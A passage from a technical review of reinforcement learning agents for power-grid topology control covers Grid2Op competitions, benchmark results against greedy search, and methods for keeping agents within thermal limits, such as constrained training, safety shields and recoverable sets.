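This example uses invented numbers but follows the usual procedure. At 18:00 on a winter evening, the loading of one line on a 36-substation grid rises to ρ = 1.03, above the activation threshold of 0.95. The network assigns a probability to each of the 208 actions on its list, and the agent simulates the four most probable actions and the option of doing nothing.

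| Action | Network's probability | Highest ρ predicted for 18:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Split substation 7, arrangement A | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| Split substation 12 | 0.22 | 1.08 |
| Split substation 7, arrangement B | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Split substation 21 | 0.06 | 1.02 |
| Do nothing | | 1.06 |

Splitting substation 12 would relieve the overloaded line but push a neighbouring line to a ρ of 1.08. So the agent chooses arrangement B at substation 7, although the neural network ranked it third. If the agent had done nothing and the overload had lasted, Grid2Op would have opened the overloaded line at 18:10. At 22:30 the highest ρ falls to 0.74, below the return threshold of 0.8. The agent then simulates rejoining the busbars and, because the predicted ρ of 0.79 is still below the threshold, rejoins them.

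Now suppose the worst single outage would push some line to ρ = 1.4 under arrangement B, but only to 1.1 under arrangement A. A grid operator might well prefer A, which also clears the overload. The agent would still choose B, because it simulates only the intact grid.

### Training the network

The agent learns only how to rank actions. According to *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), the first successful agent, in 2019, ranked them by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the sum of future rewards after action $a$ in state $s$.

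The most common method today is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which 11 of the 26 agents in van der Sar and colleagues' review use. PPO adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. A second network, the critic, predicts the future reward $V(s)$ from each state. After each action, the training program calculates the advantage, which in its simplest form is

$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

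where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the new state. The advantage measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. PPO also limits each update. With a limit of 20%, an action whose probability was 0.10 gains nothing from rising above 0.12 in that round. This prevents a few lucky episodes from overturning the whole policy.

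An untrained network chooses almost at random, and random switching soon ends the episode. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control in Power Grids* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026), episodes with random switching lasted an average of 43 out of 2,017 steps on the 36-substation grid. Many designers therefore start with imitation. A search program simulates every action on the list in many stressed states and records the best one for each. The network learns to predict these choices, and PPO then improves on them. Some teams also simulate line outages during the search, so that the examples favour actions that would withstand a failure. A network trained only by imitation can go wrong after a small mistake, because the mistake may lead to states that the examples did not cover.

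Imitation can also make a policy simpler. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate a PPO agent on the 14-substation grid. The agent mostly chose two of its 219 available actions, so a tree with 100 end points was enough, and an engineer can read it. The tree kept the grid running about 22% longer than the agent did, probably because the agent was only partly trained and still chose among similar actions at random, whereas the tree always chooses the same action in the same state. In one scenario, though, the tree briefly drove a line above ρ = 1.2.

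### Handling more actions and longer plans

The winners of a 2020 competition on the 36-substation grid combined a policy and a critic with afterstates. An afterstate is the state of the grid just after switching, before production and consumption change. Different actions that produce the same topology lead to the same afterstate, so the agent does not have to learn about each one separately. The neural network outputs a target busbar for each element instead of a score for each arrangement, so a substation with 17 elements needs 16 outputs rather than up to 65,536 scores. Since the agent may change only one substation per step, a separate rule decides the order in which substations are changed.

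The drawback is that small changes in the outputs often don't change the target topology. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization* (2023), the agent tends to settle on one effective configuration and keep it even when conditions change.

Tree search addresses the problem that a good first action may pay off only after a second. It comes from AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In Zetto and colleagues' version, the tree branches whenever ρ passes the activation threshold, and the search skips the quiet steps in between. At each branching point it follows the action with the highest value of

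$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average reward the search has found for the action so far, $P$ is the probability the network assigns to it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried each action. The constant $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to actions it has tried only a few times.

Suppose the search has made 100 trials from one state and $c$ is 1. An action with $Q = 0.90$, $P = 0.2$ and 60 trials scores about 0.93. Another with $Q = 0.85$, $P = 0.1$ and 4 trials scores 1.05, so the search tries that one next. The standard set-up allows at most 250 simulations. The agent then takes the action whose branch kept the grid running longest, and the network learns to predict that choice. This takes a lot of computing. Zetto and colleagues' agent needed about 40 million training steps, against about 100,000 for the PPO agent they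 compared it with.

Graph neural networks improve how the agent represents the grid. An ordinary network receives a fixed list of numbers and has to learn from examples which lines connect to which substations. In Dogoulis and Cordy's graph network, each busbar is a node and each line in service links two nodes. Each node combines its own data with its neighbours' data, and repeating this step carries information further across the grid. When the agent splits a substation, the links change to match. Van der Sar and colleagues cite a comparison in which graph networks trained by imitation generalised better than ordinary ones.

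Some designers divide the task among several agents. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) uses three levels: a rule decides whether to act, a learned policy chooses the substation, and either a search or a second policy chooses the arrangement. In another design, regional agents each propose an action and a coordinator picks one. Each agent then has fewer actions to learn, but it usually needs to observe as much of the grid as a single agent would, because switching in one region can change flows far away.

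### Using predicted overload risk to choose candidates

Dogoulis and Cordy avoid a fixed short list. They first simulate many actions in stressed states and train a graph network to predict the highest ρ one step after each action. In operation, this network estimates $\hat\rho(a)$ for every permitted action and keeps the $K$ lowest, with $K$ set to 512 on the two larger grids. The shortlist therefore changes with the state of the grid. A PPO policy then chooses among the candidates with probability

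$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\left(\ell(a) - \frac{\beta}{\tau}\,\hat\rho(a)\right)$$

where $\ell(a)$ is the policy's own score and the ratio $\beta/\tau$ sets the weight of the predicted risk. With a ratio of 10, an action whose predicted ρ is 0.1 lower becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other.

On the 36-substation grid, this agent earned 95% of the reward of an exhaustive one-step search. It took an average of 0.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 184 for the search. Even 184 milliseconds is tiny compared with five minutes, so the speedup probably matters most in training, which can require millions of decisions, and on grids larger than these.

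On the 118-substation grid, the agent lasted 435 of 2,017 steps on average, compared with 113 for plain PPO and 718 for a specialised agent built from a competition winner. Part of the gap to the specialised agent arises because Dogoulis and Cordy limited their agent to one change at a time, although the rules allowed several. They used only five test episodes per grid, so the exact figures are uncertain. A prediction error can also remove the best action from the shortlist, which prevents the policy from choosing it.

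### How much of the controller is learned

Van der Sar and colleagues reviewed 26 agents, 18 of which try out actions in a simulator during training, in operation or both. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* describes the winning competition entries as expert rules and brute-force simulation, with learning added for planning and a final gain in performance. Some entries that placed well used no learning.

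Zetto and colleagues tested what the learned guidance contributed to their tree search. Without it, the agent survived 7,220 of 8,064 steps at its peak, after 25 million training steps. A version guided by a learned policy and a fixed formula reached 7,250 but needed considerably more training. They suggest that the agent's "intelligence" may come more from the search and the physics-based rules than from the learned policy. Their evidence comes from a 14-substation grid, where a search can cover a large share of the useful actions. A learned ranking should matter more when the agent has 66,810 actions to choose from.

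A few agents operate without trial simulations. In Subramanian and colleagues' design, the neural network's choice goes directly to the simulated grid, although they intend the agent to advise human operators, who would check its suggestions. Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, also leave out the simulation and use a mask to set the probability of invalid actions to zero. They tested this on only five substations.

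For the other agents, the quality of a decision depends on the model that runs the trials. Grid2Op's *Simulator* describes one tool for this, which ignores cooldown times and never opens an overloaded line, so its predictions can differ from what happens next in the episode. In a control room, the trials would have to use the operator's own model of the grid, including any errors in it. Simulating a few candidates is also a limited safeguard, because its purpose is to rank them. If every candidate leaves a line overloaded, the usual procedure still picks the one with the lowest ρ, unless the designer has added a rule for refusing to act or calling an operator.

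## What agents have achieved in simulated grids

RTE and its partners have tested learned agents in public competitions since 2019, on grids that grew from 14 substations to 118. Entries that used learning won every competition, but search programs and conventional optimisers often finished close behind. In controlled tests, it has also been hard to beat a greedy search, which simulates every action on its list and takes the one with the lowest ρ.

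### The competitions, 2019 to 2023

| Competition | Substations | What was new | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Switching only | Learned ranking of actions |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance | Policy and critic with afterstates |
| Summer 2020, robustness | 36 | Attacks on lines, redispatch | Learned policy plus simulation |
| Summer 2020, adaptability | 118 | Unknown share of renewables | Same team and method |
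| 2021 | 36 | Alarms before failure | Rules plus the 2020 winner's network |
| 2022 | 118 | Batteries, very little fossil power | Tree search plus redispatch |
| 2023 | 118 | Carbon emissions of the remedies | PPO plus an optimiser |

The first competition ran for six weeks from May 2019. Reinforcement learning gave the best results, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). Van der Sar and colleagues list two winning agents. One began with imitation learning and simulated its top few actions before choosing one. The other chose actions without simulating them first. It began training on a grid whose lines never disconnected, then moved to the normal limits in stages. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) names only the agent that began with imitation learning as the winner.

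*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a summer 2020 test of agents on 24 separate simulated weeks, two from each month of the year. An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching an agent that did nothing, and 80 for finishing the week. It could earn up to 20 more points by cutting operating costs.

A team from the Chinese internet company Baidu won both tracks, scoring 59.26 for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. An agent would score about 60 by finishing 18 of the 24 weeks without any savings and doing no better than an idle agent in the other six. The organisers' rule-based system scored about 25 on the robustness track.

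Baidu's agent stayed at about 45 points, like its closest rivals, until the team changed its training method ten days before the deadline. The simulator filters the neural network's proposals before the final choice, so ordinary training cannot calculate how a small change in the network would affect that choice. The team switched to an evolutionary method, which randomly changes the network's parameters, runs episodes with each version, and moves the parameters towards the versions that did best.

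On the adaptability track, a rule-based program that simulated 200 switching actions came second with 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu. The time limit probably limited more thorough searches. Entries had 30 minutes of computing time for an evaluation of up to 48,384 steps, or about 37 milliseconds per step. A program that tries tens of thousands of arrangements cannot run that fast, but in a control room it would have minutes for each decision.

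In 2022 learning had even less of an advantage. The winner combined the tree search from the previous section with a separate optimiser for redispatch. The second-placed team used brute-force search over 314 switching actions and a conventional optimiser for generators and batteries. It also tried reinforcement learning, but could not improve its result. The third-placed agent used no learning and never split a substation. Its designers picked 1,000 line-switching actions at random, combined them with redispatch, and had the agent take whichever option lowered the highest ρ most.

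Agents in the 2023 L2RPN competition could see a forecast for the next hour and had to limit the emissions caused by their corrective actions, according to *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024) by Artelys, the French consultancy that finished second. The top two entries both used a PPO policy, trained first by imitation, for switching and an optimiser for generation. The winner's designers chose its switching actions with three search programs. One looked for the best response to an ordinary overload, one for the best response to an attack, and one for actions that would limit the damage from a future attack.

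Van der Sar and colleagues list these results under a competition in Delft, but Artelys entered the competition that the Île-de-France region helped to organise. According to Rajaei's announcement, *L2RPN Delft 2023*, the Delft event admitted only students and researchers in the Netherlands.

### Raising the alarm before failing

In the 2021 competition, agents had to run the 36-substation grid through maintenance and line attacks, and also alert a human operator when they predicted they would fail. If the grid then collapsed, an agent gained points for having raised the alarm in good time, and more if it had named the correct area out of three. It lost points if the grid collapsed without a timely alarm. An attention budget limited how often agents could raise the alarm.

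The winning agent first tried a single switching action, then a sequence of them, then redispatch, and finally opening lines. It raised the alarm when it could not clear the overload. That failure is a reliable sign of trouble, but it comes late because Grid2Op opens an overloaded line after about ten minutes. The second-placed team ran the grid with a greedy search over 208 actions and used rules and a neural network to decide on alarms. The third-placed team used tree search, which can reveal a collapse in simulation before it happens.

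None of the three teams published a paper on its entry, as far as van der Sar and colleagues know. The teams' ranking does not show how many collapses each agent warned of in time or how many of its alarms were false, and a control room would need both figures before relying on such an agent. The competition tested whether an agent could predict its own failure. Nobody responded to the alarms, so it did not test whether a person taking over at that moment could have saved the grid.

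### Learned agents against greedy search

Competition entries differ in so many ways that the rankings cannot show how much learning contributed. Van der Sar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on the 14-substation grid, testing agents on 28-day episodes that they had not trained on. They trained each PPO agent five times and averaged the results. PPO and the greedy search chose from the same 133 actions and used the same activation threshold.

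| Agent | Episodes completed | Time survived | Time survived under attack | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0% | 20.9% | 1.9% | |
| Greedy search | 100% | 100% | 9.0% | 370 ms |
| PPO | 78.6% | 87.3% | 4.7% | 2 ms |
| PPO trained under attack | 35.4% | 57.9% | 5.7% | 2 ms |

Greedy search outperformed PPO on survival in both settings. PPO was nearly 200 times faster, though both methods fit easily within a five-minute step. PPO's one advantage was that the grid spent about half as large a share of the time overloaded as it did under greedy search.

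Combining the best design choices from all the experiments raised the share of episodes PPO completed to 94%, and a variant with more inputs reached 97.8%. Under attack, a similar combined agent limited to nine actions survived 8.6% of the time. Greedy search with the same nine actions survived 9.9% of the time and took only 31 milliseconds per decision.

Van der Sar and colleagues report that agents trained only by imitation have outperformed greedy search while using less computing time. One of these agents had learned from both greedy search and a second search program that took line failures into account, so it had better examples to imitate than greedy search alone would have provided.

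The 2026 results do not change this picture much. In Zetto and colleagues' tests, the tree-search agent survived 98% of the time, compared with 92% for a well-tuned PPO agent and 10.5% for an idle one. A basic learning agent survived 1.1% of the time, less than the idle agent. Their comparison table does not include a greedy search, although one tested by van der Sar and colleagues completed every episode on a 14-substation grid. Those earlier tests may have been easier, because the idle agent lasted about twice as long in them.

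Dogoulis and Cordy compared their agent with greedy search on their two smaller grids. On the 14-substation grid, both survived all five test weeks, and greedy search earned only marginally more reward. On the 36-substation grid, which had planned maintenance but no attacks, greedy search again earned slightly more reward. Their agent lasted 1,774 of 2,017 steps on that grid, compared with 1,391 for PPO.

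A specialised agent adapted from the 2023 winner beat Dogoulis and Cordy's agent on the 118-substation grid. It lasted about two and a half days of the week against an opponent that could disconnect up to three lines at once. Dogoulis and Cordy had restricted it to switching, so it ran without the full version's optimiser, which adjusts generation.

### RL2Grid

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built the *RL2Grid* benchmark to make results comparable, because competition entries had each used their own inputs and lists of actions. They worked with staff from RTE, the German grid operator 50Hertz and its British counterpart. The benchmark's standard tasks each last about a month and use grids of 14, 36 or 118 substations. The table shows the average share of the month that PPO survived with a list of 50 switching actions. The idle rule is an activation threshold of 0.95, and the recovery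 rule also restores the original topology in calm periods.

| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36, maintenance and attacks | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118, maintenance, attacks and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Two other learning methods survived no more than 27% of the month on the larger grids. The best result on those grids was 29%, or about eight days. PPO agents that could only change generation survived between 8% and 25% of the month, even on the smallest grid.

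These agents were basic versions trained for at most 48 hours, so the figures understate what a specialised agent can do. The month-long episodes also make the results look worse than those of the week-long competitions. The main tables compare only learning methods, so they do not show how much of the shortfall a greedy search would have avoided.

Marchesini and colleagues also trained agents with explicit penalties for cutting off customers or overloading lines. On the 14-substation grid, these agents had worse survival and more severe overloads than agents trained without the penalties. The researchers suspect that the penalties made it hard for the agents to learn the task at all.

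### Attacks, faulty readings and unfamiliar grids

*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) compares leading entries from the two competitions of 2020. The agents from the summer competition, which included an opponent that simulated attacks, did better than the spring entry both with and without attacks, and the spring entry's score fell much more sharply under attack. Training against the opponent may have made the summer agents more robust, but the difference could also reflect that different teams built the agents and that the later teams could learn from the earlier competition.

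The experiments by van der Sar and colleagues isolate the effect of the opponent better, although the two agents' training settings also differed somewhat. Training under attack added about one percentage point to survival under attack but cut the share of ordinary episodes completed from 78.6% to 35.4%. The agent seems to have learned poorly because its training episodes ended so soon. The attacks may also have been too harsh, since an agent learns little from failed episodes in which no action could have saved the grid. Van der Sar and colleagues cite another team's finding that the grid becomes almost inoperable when some of the attacked lines are out.

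In the competitions, agents received the complete and exact state of the grid at every step, so a high score doesn't show how well an agent would handle small measurement errors. One experiment by van der Sar and colleagues offers an indirect estimate. They ran PPO agents trained to act at ρ = 0.95 with other activation thresholds.

| Threshold in use | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2% |
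| 0.90 | 42% |
| 0.95 | 79% |
| 0.99 | 92% |

If every line's loading read 5% too high, an agent with a threshold of 0.95 would start acting at a true ρ of about 0.90. The lower thresholds in the experiment had much the same effect on timing and nearly halved the number of completed episodes. The comparison is rough, since faulty readings would also distort the neural network's inputs, but it suggests that designers should test an agent with realistic measurement errors before trusting its score.

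Agents do not yet transfer from one grid to another. A policy's outputs correspond to particular switches in particular substations, so a different grid needs a new list of actions and new training. Dogoulis and Cordy note that the 2023 winner's agent cannot run on their smaller grids unless someone regenerates its list of actions, which takes a huge amount of computing. Their own method works on three grids, but they trained it separately for each. In 2025, van der Sar and colleagues wrote that nobody in this field had explored transfer learning, in which an agent reuses what it learned on one task for another.

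The adaptability track of 2020 set an easier test, in which the grid stayed the same and the share of renewable energy varied between 10% and 30%. Agents trained on five energy mixes spanning this range, then faced unknown mixes within it. A real grid operator would also need the agent to cope with lines, power stations and customers added after training ended.

### What the simulated grids leave out

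The most important gap for everyday operation is that the rules check only N-0. The usual reply is that an opponent pushes agents towards N-1 security, because a grid that cannot withstand losing a line will eventually collapse under attack. *Managing power grids through topology actions* provides some evidence for this. It extended the runner-up from the 2020 robustness track by adding actions that would keep the grid secure after a line failure. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the agent's score rose from 46.89 to 49.12, although it also had other improvements.

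An occasional attack is still a much weaker test than an N-1 check. Suppose an opponent disconnects one of ten lines at a random time each day, and the topology the agent usually chooses leaves the grid vulnerable to the loss of one of those lines for an hour a day. The chance that an attack exposes this weakness is 1 in 240 per day, so it would take about eight months on average, whereas an N-1 check would find it at once. If the dangerous line is not on the opponent's list, the attacks will never expose it. In the 2020 competition, the opponent chose among the most heavily loaded lines, which is a reasonable way to disrupt the grid but can miss a lightly loaded line whose loss matters.

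Surviving an attack does not show that the grid was secure beforehand. The agent can let a line overload and spend the next few minutes correcting it, whereas the N-1 rule requires flows to be within their limits after a single failure. A grid operator that allows corrective action might accept this if its lines have suitable emergency ratings. The attacks also go beyond N-1 in that the 118-substation grid can lose three lines at once. Marchesini and colleagues want future benchmarks to check every possible single failure or to use an opponent tailored to the agent under test.

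Grid2Op's handling of voltage and balancing matters less on a grid where heat is the main constraint, but it would matter a great deal in conditions like those in Spain in April 2025, when lightly loaded lines pushed up the voltage. The simplified protection timer is a problem on any grid, because a real relay may trip much sooner. Marchesini and colleagues add that real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, while the simulator allows a short overload without penalty.

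The simulated grids leave out short-circuit levels, which affects the actions that agents use most. When staff join two busbars, a fault on either one draws current from the lines on both. If each group of lines can feed 30,000 amperes into a fault and the breakers can interrupt 50,000, a fault on the joined busbars could reach 60,000 amperes, more than the breakers can safely clear. The usual rule of returning every substation to a single busbar in calm periods could therefore be dangerous where the operator keeps a substation split to limit fault current. Engineers can fix this fairly easily by calculating the fault currents in advance and removing unsafe arrangements from the agent's options.

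Dynamic stability is harder to add. Grid2Op calculates one steady state every five minutes and skips everything in between, including whether the generators stay synchronized after a switch moves. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) explain in *Power Grid Topology Control* that switching affects stability as well as flows, and they treat the transition between topologies as a separate problem that becomes more important as switching becomes more frequent. An agent can therefore choose a good final topology and still cause a disturbance during the transition. Checking for this requires simulating the grid in time steps of a fraction of a second, which would slow training considerably.

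The simulations also omit some equipment limits. In a real substation, staff cannot connect every element to every busbar, and each substation can connect only a limited number of elements. Either restriction could rule out an action that an agent often uses. Wear is probably a smaller concern. Marchesini and colleagues note that engineers disagree about how often they can safely switch each component, but Han and colleagues put the life of many breakers at tens of thousands of operations. At ten operations a day, a breaker that lasts for 20,000 would need replacing after about five and a half years. The trained agents in van der Sar and colleagues' experiments returned substations to their original layout only two to four times in a typical month without attacks.

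The simulated grids are also small, and their data are synthetic. According to Marchesini and colleagues, a real transmission grid may have hundreds or thousands of nodes, so even the 118-substation grid, which basic agents keep running for about a week, is at the lower end of what a grid operator would need.

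## Keeping a learned controller's actions within limits

Even the better agents in the last section sometimes overload a line or fail to prevent a blackout. Researchers have tried to avoid these failures by penalising dangerous outcomes in training, training the agent under an explicit limit, and checking each action before it is carried out. Checking comes closest to guaranteeing safety, but only if the controller has a safe alternative when an action fails the check.

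### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method lowers the reward when a line overloads. Marchesini and colleagues use a weighted sum:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

The middle term adds up the spare capacity on all lines, counting an overload as negative. The weights used were the best-performing of several tried, which for switching were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3.

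A sum like this lets the agent offset an overload on one line with lower loading on others. Suppose an action raises one line from ρ = 0.9 to 1.1 and lowers ten similar lines by 0.05 each. Total spare capacity rises by 0.3 of a line's limit, so the agent gets a higher reward for causing the overload than for avoiding it.

A larger penalty helps only up to a point, because a risky action can still earn more reward than it loses in expected penalties. If a blackout carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, the expected penalty is 0.1 points, so the action is still worth taking if it earns an extra 0.2 points. The designer could raise the penalty, but the agent can learn from it only if a blackout occurs in training, which at those odds would take about 10,000 attempts on average. Penalties therefore don't guarantee that any single action is safe.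 At best, training finds the policy that earns the highest average reward in conditions like those it trained on.

### Constrained training

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the safety cost separate from the reward. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for every step with an overload, and sets a limit $d$ on its expected total over an episode, $J_C$. The agent should then earn as much reward $J_R$ as it can while keeping $J_C \le d$. Most methods combine the two with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

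$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to raise $\mathcal{L}$ and updates the multiplier as it goes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \kappa\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

Suppose the limit $d$ is 10 overloaded steps a month and the step size $\kappa$ is 0.05. If the policy averages 14, the penalty weight $\lambda$ rises by 0.2 and overloads are penalized more heavily. If it averages 6, $\lambda$ falls by 0.2. Because $\lambda$ adjusts this way, the designer no longer has to guess the right penalty for an overload.

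If training converges to a policy that meets the limit, the policy's average cost stays within $d$ in conditions like those in training. A single month can still be much worse. An average limit of ten overloaded steps a month would allow nine months with none and a tenth with 100, which is more than eight hours of overload.

Real limits apply at every moment. Marchesini and colleagues approximate this by setting the allowed expected cost, $d$, to zero for cutting off customers or splitting the grid. Meeting that limit would rule these events out, because costs are never negative and so cannot cancel. But a neural network rarely reaches exactly zero, and until it does, the multiplier keeps rising and gradually outweighs the reward. This may partly explain why their constrained agents did worse than ordinary ones even on the 14-substation grid.

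*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a different task, scheduling 54 generators on a 118-node grid in half-hour steps without switching. The table shows how often lines overloaded.

| Conditions | PPO | PPO with multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 36% | 6% |
| Line ratings cut by 15% | 49% | 16% |
| Demand raised by 15% | 41% | 9% |

Constrained training also eliminated shortfalls in reserve generation, which occurred in 7% of cases with ordinary PPO. Constrained training raised the operating cost from £1.58 million to £3.50 million a day, compared with £4.34 million for keeping every generator running. The overload rate nearly tripled when the ratings fell by 15%, which is about the error that misjudging a light wind can cause. Pan and colleagues caution that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safe operation of a real grid.

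### Adding a language model to training

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) combined constrained training with a language model in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*. Their safety cost is a weighted sum of the share of nodes with abnormal voltage and the share of lines above their limit. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), which, like PPO, trains a policy alongside a critic, a network that predicts future reward. They added a second critic to predict future safety cost.

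Every 200 training steps, the program selects stored examples of actions that earned a low reward. It describes each situation in text to the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, including the overloaded lines, the abnormal voltages and the action taken. The language model proposes a different busbar assignment, the simulator carries it out, and the program stores the result beside the original example. The language model is not used after training, so it cannot send a bad action to the grid. Using the language model lengthened training from about 5 hours to 35.

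| Grid | Method | Steps survived | Steps with an overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 substations | Ordinary SAC | 518 | 2.49% |
| | Physics rule instead of language model | 514 | 0.45% |
| | Full method | 1,028 | 0.82% |
| 118 substations | Ordinary SAC | 92 | 1.03% |
| | Physics rule instead of language model | 69 | 0.94% |
| | Full method | 357 | 0.42% |

The full method kept both grids running longest, but the physics rule, which simulates a few corrective actions and picks the best, led to fewer overloads on the smaller grid. The full method kept the larger grid running for only about 30 hours on average. Its overload rate there works out to one or two steps per episode, so a low overload rate did little to prevent an early collapse.

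It is unclear how much the safety constraint contributed. The policy pays a penalty only if the predicted cost exceeds a tolerated level of 1, but the network that predicts the cost can only output values between 0 and 1. With the published settings, the penalty would never apply and the multiplier would never change, so the improvement would have come mainly from the better examples. The published weights are also inconsistent, since training counts voltage violations nine times as heavily as overloads and the evaluation does the reverse. These may be mistakes in the write-up and not in the program.

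### Shields that simulate each action

A safety shield checks the agent's choices during operation. It simulates the proposed action $a$ in the present state $s$ and lets it through only if

$$\max_{\ell}\ \hat\rho_\ell(s,a) \le \rho_{\max}$$

where $\hat\rho_\ell$ is the predicted loading of line $\ell$ one step later. Many of the agents described earlier also simulate actions, but only to rank them, whereas a shield can reject one outright. It needs no knowledge of how the neural network works, unlike formal verification, which tries to prove properties of the network itself. If the simulation is accurate, an action that passes the check will not leave any line above $\rho_{\max}$ at the next step.

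In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a shield of this kind in Grid2Op with a threshold of 0.98. Each episode lasted up to 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. In the hierarchical agents, an upper policy proposes a goal for the topology and a lower layer carries it out. Malik trained all the agents on the 14-substation grid and ran them on the larger grid without retraining.

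| Test | Agent | Steps survived | Average peak ρ | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, forced outages | Plain PPO | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Shield only | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchy and shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Plain PPO | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchy only | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Hierarchy and shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

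The shield roughly tripled the PPO agent's survival time after an outage. Malik describes safety as enforced regardless of the policy's quality, but the average peak of 1.14 contradicts this, since the average could not exceed 0.98 if the shield kept every line below that level.

The likely explanation is that the shield does nothing after vetoing an action, as described in Malik's appendix, although according to the main text it looks for a similar action that is safe. In the appendix, the agent can also only do nothing or disconnect a single line, and cannot reconnect one. When an outage has already overloaded the grid, disconnecting another line seldom helps, so the shield rejects the proposal and the overload continues.

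The hierarchical agent triggered the shield only once every four episodes on average, so its advantage after an outage probably came from the policy. Testing the hierarchy without the shield under forced outages would show whether it did, but Malik does not report such a test.

The results on the larger grid provide little evidence about safety because every agent completed every episode. The difference in peak loading between 0.88 and 0.87 is negligible, and the peak was higher with the shield alone than with no shield. Malik gives the grid 118 nodes in one place but elsewhere lists 59 lines and 37 loads, which match the 36-substation grid. Malik also reports no comparison with an idle agent. The only alternative to doing nothing was to disconnect lines, so an agent that did nothing for 17 hours might have done just as well.

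### When doing nothing is unsafe

A grid cannot stop and wait for a technician, as a lift can when it detects a fault, because power keeps flowing whether or not anyone acts. After an outage, doing nothing may leave a line overloaded until a relay disconnects it, which may set off a cascade.

A shield can even leave the grid worse off by rejecting an action that would reduce an overload without clearing it. Suppose an outage leaves one line at ρ = 1.20, and the agent proposes an action that would reduce this to 1.02. A shield with a threshold of 0.98 rejects the action, so the line stays at 1.20. If the shield had allowed the action, a second one might have cleared the remaining overload.

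The designer can avoid this by having the shield compare the proposed action with doing nothing and choose whichever gives the lower ρ. This rule is sensible, but it no longer guarantees that any line stays within its limit. For that guarantee, the controller needs a safe fallback from every state the grid can reach.

Load shedding is an obvious fallback because it takes effect within seconds and usually relieves the lines that supply the disconnected customers. But it can be unsafe when voltage is already too high, because disconnecting customers can raise it further, as happened in Spain in 2025. A guarantee that relies on load shedding also lets the controller cut off customers whenever its other choices go wrong, so the designer would still need to limit how often that happens.

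### Recoverable sets

Control engineers express the need for a fallback as a condition on a set of states. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a set of states in which every line is within its limit. The set is control-invariant if

$$\text{for every } s \in \mathcal{R} \text{ there is an action } a \text{ such that } f(s,a,w) \in \mathcal{R} \text{ for every } w \in \mathcal{W}$$

Here $f$ gives the next state, and $\mathcal{W}$ is the list of disturbances the designer chose to cover, such as changes in load and single outages. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) explains that there is then a switching strategy that never leaves $\mathcal{R}$. If a shield allows only actions that keep the grid in $\mathcal{R}$, another such action will always be available at the next step. The grid stays within its limits however badly the policy performs, provided that the grid starts in $\mathcal{R}$,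 the model is correct and no disturbance falls outside $\mathcal{W}$.

This definition is stricter than necessary for thermal limits, because a line can tolerate a short overload. A state can instead count as recoverable if, after any disturbance in $\mathcal{W}$, the controller can bring every line back within its limit before a conductor overheats or a relay trips.

Suppose that in the corridor of three 400 MW lines, redispatch can shift 5 MW of generation a minute from the sending end to the city, and the conductors can carry the overload for 15 minutes after an outage. The controller can then remove 75 MW in time, so the corridor can recover from the loss of one line at up to 875 MW, provided the relays don't trip at about ρ = 1.09. A one-step shield that tests only the intact grid would accept 1,150 MW, because each line would be at ρ = 0.96. If one line then failed, the other two would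 be at ρ = 1.44.

The recovery is still incomplete at 875 MW, because the corridor is not N-1 secure again until the flow falls to 400 MW. Reducing the flow from 800 MW to 400 MW at 5 MW a minute takes another 80 minutes. A guarantee based only on redispatch would have to assume that no second line fails during that time.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes a set like $\mathcal{R}$ with a single number, $h(s)$, which is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a controller that acts in steps, *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) gives the condition

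$$h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t) \ge -\alpha\, h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

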